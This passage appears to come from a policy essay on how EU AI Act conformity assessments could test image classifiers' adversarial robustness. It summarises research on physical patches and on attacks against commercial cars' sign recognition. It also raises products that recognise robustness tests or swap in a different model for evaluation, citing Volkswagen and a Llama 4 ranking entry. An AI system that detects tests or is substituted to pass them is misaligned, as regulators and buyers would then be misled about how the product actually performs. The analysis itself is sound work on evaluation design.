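A conformity factor is a guard band that sets the pass threshold above the legal limit, so the people who breathe the air bear the doubt about the measurement. OIML reports that type approval in legal metrology uses only guard bands that make the threshold stricter than the limit. Part of the allowance was still reasonable, because a portable analyser can read too high as well as too low, and a manufacturer shouldn't lose its approval because of a faulty reading. Engineers could also measure the analyser's error by comparing it with laboratory equipment on the same car, which gave the Commission a basis for reducing the margin.

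Neither argument applies to attacks. A provider whose system scores 47% may attribute a point or two of the shortfall to the choice of images, but can't claim that the attack was unfairly strong. No laboratory instrument can measure how much the attack missed.

Applying the factors mechanically would give absurd results. A requirement of 50% robust accuracy permits failures on 50% of the images. A factor of 1.1 would raise the permitted failures to 55% and lower the pass mark to 45%. A factor of 1.43 would lower the pass mark to 28.5%. A factor of 2.1 would permit failures on 105% of the images, so every product would pass.

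A standards committee might still want to be lenient at first, since even the best published classifiers fail on many images. It would do better to set a lower requirement with an expiry date than to describe the leniency as measurement uncertainty, because the public could then see how much robustness was required. Such a choice might also be harder to challenge than the Commission's, because the cities could point to a limit of 80 mg in legislation, whereas Article 15 contains no number for robustness that a committee could be accused of changing.

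### When the authority has a stronger attack

Suppose the provider of the classifier with 560 survivors declares a robust accuracy of at least 50% and starts selling it. Two years later, a market surveillance authority tests the classifier on 1,000 new images from the same source, using a newer attack with the same perturbation budget, and only 460 survive. The provider replies that it followed the prescribed method and that its laboratory still gets about 560 when repeating the original test.

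Both results can be correct. If the provider declared "at least 50% under AutoAttack", the newer attack's result doesn't contradict the declaration, and the authority would have to run AutoAttack itself to check it. If the provider declared robust accuracy without naming an attack, the newer result does contradict the declaration.

Ordinary laboratories often struggle to settle such disagreements. JCGM says the uncertainty of the method itself is perhaps the hardest to evaluate, because other methods, some still unknown, might give different results that seem equally valid. With attacks, the two results are not equally valid, because the provider can check the authority's altered pictures for itself. It would therefore be a serious mistake to average the two scores, which would give 51%, just above the requirement.

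An inspector of scales would treat the stronger attack like a better test weight. Even with an allowance for sampling error, the authority's result puts robust accuracy below about 48.6%, so the declaration is wrong and the provider must fix or withdraw the product, even though it made the declaration honestly two years earlier. Under the emissions approach with a factor of 1.1, the pass mark would be 45% and the classifier would stay on sale. A customer who read "at least 50%" would then be in much the same position as the three cities.

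A closer result would be harder to judge. If 485 images survived, the score of 48.5% would be below the requirement but above the 47.4% limit for guarded rejection. Guarded acceptance would keep such a product off the market before sale, when the provider has to show conformity, but an authority that has to show non-conformity after sale could not remove it. OIML draws a similar distinction in legal metrology, suggesting that guard bands may suit the approval of a new type while shared risk is acceptable for periodic checks. For scales the two rules differ very little, but for a classifier the range of undecided results could cover most products.

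Under the AI Act, a provider must demonstrate conformity if an authority makes a reasoned request. But a provider that has followed a harmonised standard is presumed to conform, so if that standard prescribed AutoAttack, the authority would have to overcome the presumption. The Act also lets authorities demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with the rules but still presents a risk, so an authority could require a repair without first proving that the original declaration was false.

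The law is already moving in this direction for manufacturers of measuring instruments. In *Meaning of the EU cybersecurity legislation for measuring instruments*, Cachón, Brunn and Gobbi (2026) contrast two models. In the classic one, a product must conform when it enters the market, and the user pays for later checks, typically every one to three years. In the newer one, which includes the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer must keep the product secure and provide free security updates for a support period, which Cachón and colleagues expect to last at least five years in many cases.

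Cachón and two colleagues all work for Mettler-Toledo, which makes scales, so they have a reason to stress the burden of providing support. They point out that a 15-year-old design sold in December 2027 could need support until December 2032, even if nobody maintains its operating system any longer. They also expect AI to speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities, which would make that support more expensive.

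The newer model suits robustness better, because a score is most likely to be wrong about attacks that nobody had tried at the time of sale. It makes sense to assign each doubt to whoever can reduce it. The provider can test more images and hire better attackers, so it should bear the doubt about sampling and about attacks already published when it signed the declaration. It can't test against an attack that doesn't exist yet, but once one appears, it can repair the product more easily than its customers can.

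In the dispute above, the provider would then have to retrain the classifier or withdraw it. To decide whether the provider should also pay a fine, the authority could attack the original version again, using only methods published before the declaration. If a competent laboratory could have found the failures at the time, the provider should have found them too.

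## Does a passed test describe the product in use?

A provider may find every weakness a competent laboratory could find and still have looked for the wrong kind. The declaration in the running example covers small pixel changes, which somebody uploading a picture file can make. Somebody standing in front of a camera can't make them and would more likely use a sticker, a printed pattern or a mask, while a job applicant can rewrite a CV. A score for small pixel changes is useful against these last two attackers only if it also predicts how well the product handles their methods.

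### From pixel changes to other attacks

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 image classifiers built to resist attacks, using six attacks that most of them had not been trained for. Two of the six still limit the pixel distance, but set a higher limit or measure the distance differently. Of the other four, one shifts the picture's colours, one bends the picture slightly, and two limit the change with a measure of visual similarity that a neural network calculates.

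Accuracy was lower under the new attacks than under the familiar one, on average by 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ∞, 42 points for CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2, and 22 points for ImageNet models trained for ℓ∞. These averages depend on how strong Li and colleagues made the new attacks, and no particular amount of bending an image is equivalent to a budget of 4/255.

A model's score at one pixel distance explained more than 70% of the variation in scores at other pixel distances and budgets. It also predicted the results of the colour attack well. But for CIFAR-10 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, it explained almost none of the variation under the bending attack or under one of the two similarity attacks.

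The ranking can therefore mislead a buyer. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model kept 70.7% accuracy under the familiar attack but averaged 35.8% under the six new ones. A model ranked 70th kept 53.8% under the familiar attack and averaged 46.2% under the new ones. Some of the lower-ranked model's advantage under the new attacks may be because those attacks, run with fixed settings, worked badly on it.

Training against one kind of change can even make a model worse against another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found this for models trained to resist bending. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that such a trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting. When they trained a classifier of handwritten digits against three pixel distances at once, it reached only 50% robust accuracy, partly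 because of gradient masking. A committee that adds kinds of attack to a standard can't assume that products will keep their scores on the existing ones, so it would have to set the pass marks together.

### Printed patterns

A camera never captures a sticker exactly as the attacker designed it. An easy way to test a sticker is to paste its image into photographs, tilting and shrinking it to imitate different viewpoints. To check how well this works, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, printed patterns meant to make a classifier report a label of the attacker's choice, stuck them on seven objects, including three traffic signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed the objects from many positions. They compared the attack success rate in these photographs with the rates from pasting and from their own method, which builds the pattern into a 3D reconstruction of the scene.

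| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | Pasted pattern | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m, under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| all photographs | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

At close range and from the side, the pasted pattern predicted that the attack would succeed about 60% of the time, but the real one almost never worked. Head-on, the pasted pattern was too weak, so a laboratory using it could pass a product that real stickers fool more often than the test indicates. These errors partly cancel out, so the overall figures differ by only 6.5 points, and a laboratory that validated the method on the overall figure might well approve it. The 3D reconstruction was much more accurate at close range but overstated the danger beyond 3 metres. Yuan and Zhang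 made this comparison with only one classifier.

Natural disturbances can make an adversarial attack more damaging. The AI Act deals with the two in separate paragraphs, but they can occur together, as when rain falls on a road sign with an adversarial sticker. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), adversarial patches cut the accuracy of one network, ResNet-18, from 76.08% to 29.78%. ResNet-50 scored 60.85% with patches alone and 12.49% when the pictures also contained impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Noise causes errors even without patches, so the combination doesn't account for the whole drop. But a laboratory that tested patches and noise separately would not have measured the 12.49% accuracy.

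### The model and the product around it

A pattern that fools a model may fail against the finished product. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. But in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used published attacks to try to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four commercial car models, with less success. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the AI model used to design the attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, but the same difference between model and finished product could appear in any product built around a camera.

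Wang and colleagues think a major reason may be that commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker must then fool the model at every moment when it could detect the sign, whereas fooling it once is enough to create a fake one. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, it hides a real sign with probability pⁿ and creates a fake one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula given earlier for repeated attempts on a chatbot. With 20 moments, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it throughout only about 12% of the time. An attack that creates a fake sign just 10% of the time at each moment produces a false detection about 88% of the time. Successive video frames are similar, so the moments aren't independent and the true figures would be less extreme. But when Wang and colleagues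 took this memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access.

A test of the model alone can therefore make the product look much weaker or much stronger than it is, depending on what the attacker wants. The 28 failures don't prove that the cars are robust, because Wang and colleagues had to design their attacks on public models instead of the cars' own. It makes sense to search for weaknesses in the model, where attacks need few resources and are repeatable, and then try the most damaging attacks on the complete product.

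### Updates and new assessments

Even a test of the complete product covers only the laboratory version. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment for a system modified in this way, even if it stays with its current user. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of such a modification.

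Many ordinary updates are harder to classify. Schnurr (2026) gives examples from recruitment software in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The employer might retrain the software on recent applications or lower the cut-off for the shortlist, or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model. Whether any of these counts as a substantial modification depends largely on what the initial assessment covered. An employer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Guidelines on this question were still in preparation in June 2026. An EU document on IPEX, a platform for exchange between parliaments, also lists planned guidelines on monitoring after sale.

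Suppose the provider in the running example retrains its classifier every month. If its initial assessment covered monthly retraining and set a minimum attacked accuracy of 62%, a drop from 65% to 63% is probably not a substantial modification. Without such a plan, the same drop might count as one. Providers therefore have a reason to write broad plans, and Schnurr describes the scope of the initial assessment as a strategic choice. A useful plan would name the test to repeat and the lowest acceptable score. It would also require comparing each version with the one originally assessed, because otherwise twelve monthly drops of one point could lower attacked accuracy from 65% to 53% without anyone having to act.

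The Commission's *Blue Guide* to product rules lets manufacturers skip tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. Retraining can change every parameter in a network, so a provider could seldom skip the robustness test on that ground. This favours fixed attack programs and automatic verifiers, which a provider can rerun for each version, over slower expert evaluations.

An unchanged product can also behave differently when something it depends on changes. In Schnurr's example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of an operation, and a second system uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm about the patient afterwards. An update to the first can make the second less reliable. A new camera or image filter could also make an unchanged classifier easier to fool. One question in draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is whether a software update enables new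 attack scenarios, and that would be a sensible question under the AI Act too.

A newly published attack doesn't trigger a new assessment, because the system hasn't changed. Article 72 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to collect and review data on their systems in use. The unofficial guide *EU AI Act · Article 72*, from agentliability-eu, describes how this duty connects to risk management and the reporting of serious incidents.

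Frequent errors are easier to find in such data than successful attacks are. If one impostor a week gets through a gate that handles 10,000 people a day, that is one error in 70,000, and the log shows it as a normal entry. The provider would learn more by regularly sending its own testers through the gate with the latest attacks, much as airports test baggage screening with hidden dummy weapons.

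### Products fitted to the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of certified products that performed well mainly in the test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements taken with portable analysers while driving three diesel cars on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed in the laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit, so existing technology could largely meet it on the road.

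In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. Outside the test, it weakened the emission controls. About 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

The United States and the EU had already banned these "defeat devices", but the bans had not been enough. The EU kept its laboratory test and added the road test mentioned earlier in connection with conformity factors. Testers drive the car for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic in town, in the country and on a motorway. No two trips are identical, so the result is harder to reproduce, but the test is also harder for software to recognise.

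An AI product could detect a robustness test fairly easily, since Square Attack, for example, may send thousands of nearly identical pictures. A provider could also submit a different model from the one it sells. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its language model Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where it came second. The publicly released version later came 32nd. The ranking measures popularity, not resistance to attack, but a provider could make the same substitution in a conformity test unless the laboratory checked that the tested model was identical to the one sold.

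The AI Act does not explicitly ban defeat devices, but a provider whose product met the requirements only in the laboratory would still breach its obligations. Owotogbe and colleagues note that the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Providers can also fit a product to a test without deceiving anyone. Adversarially trained classifiers show little sign of the tailoring to AutoAttack that Croce and colleagues wanted to prevent, since their scores have held up well against stronger attacks at the same distance. There is stronger evidence that developers can fit models to the distance and budget a benchmark uses.

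In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers against increasingly large ℓ∞ changes, then tested them on six other attacks, including bending, artificial fog and artificial snow. On the paper's scale, a score of 100 means that a model did as well as the best models trained against the attack being tested.

| ℓ∞ budget in training, in steps per pixel value | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against six other attacks |
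|---|---|---|
| none | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a budget of 4, training for the ℓ∞ test also made the classifiers much better against the other attacks. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 added another 6.5 points to the ℓ∞ score, but it lowered the average for the other attacks by 4.7 points and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 79.8% to 74.5%. A developer who cared only about an ℓ∞ ranking would choose 16, though most customers would probably be better off with 8.

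### Secret and rotating tests

Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train against their six test attacks. Researchers may comply, but a company whose sales depend on the result has little reason to. An authority could keep its attacks secret or choose different ones for each test.

Either option makes results harder to reproduce. Suppose an authority has 12 kinds of attack and each laboratory draws four at random. A classifier keeps 70% accuracy under 11 of them and 40% under the twelfth. About one laboratory in three will draw the twelfth attack and report a worst result of 40%, while the others will report 70%, even though all of them ran the test correctly. If the attacks also stay secret afterwards, the provider can't check the 40% or find out what to repair.

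It would be better for the authority to make one draw for all laboratories, deposit a sealed copy of the attacks, settings and test images with a neutral body, and publish them after the test. Anyone could then repeat that round, and the next products would face a new draw. The standard could publicly describe all 12 attacks and the drawing procedure, which should be consistent with the Court of Justice's ruling on public access.

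Scores from different rounds wouldn't be directly comparable, because one draw may be harder than another. Laboratories could estimate the difference in difficulty by testing the same few reference models in every round.

For attacks that run entirely in software, using all 12 would often be simpler, despite the extra computing cost. Random draws are more useful for printed patterns, camera positions and lighting, because testing each combination takes a person's time.

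### When a simpler test is good enough

Manufacturers can fairly reply that every product test simplifies real use, from the furnace test for fire doors to the speed profile that cars follow in the laboratory. Others can repeat a test only if the laboratory holds conditions constant, so an authority that insisted on complete realism would have no usable test.

A simplified test is acceptable if products that do better in the test generally also do better in use, and if the cheapest way to raise the score is to improve the product. The laboratory emissions test for cars failed on both counts. Cars with similar laboratory results had enormously different emissions on the road, and it was cheaper for manufacturers to install software that recognised the test than to make the exhaust cleaner.

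An ℓ∞ test at 4/255 is a reasonable simplification for a service that receives uploaded image files, if the likely attackers want to make changes too small to notice. It is a poor one for a camera at a gate, because the results of Li and colleagues give little reason to expect that a model with a good score would also resist masks or printed patterns. For such a camera, the authority should use the ℓ∞ test only to find weak models early, and base its decision on physical attacks against the complete product.

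A standards committee could check a proposed cheap test before adopting it by running both that test and realistic attacks on, say, 20 products. It should compare the results separately for each kind of attack and each viewing condition, since Yuan and Zhang's overall figures looked much better than the individual ones. If both methods ranked the products in much the same order, the cheap test could replace most of the expensive ones. The committee would have to repeat the comparison every few years with new products, because manufacturers would by then have designed them with the cheap test in mind.
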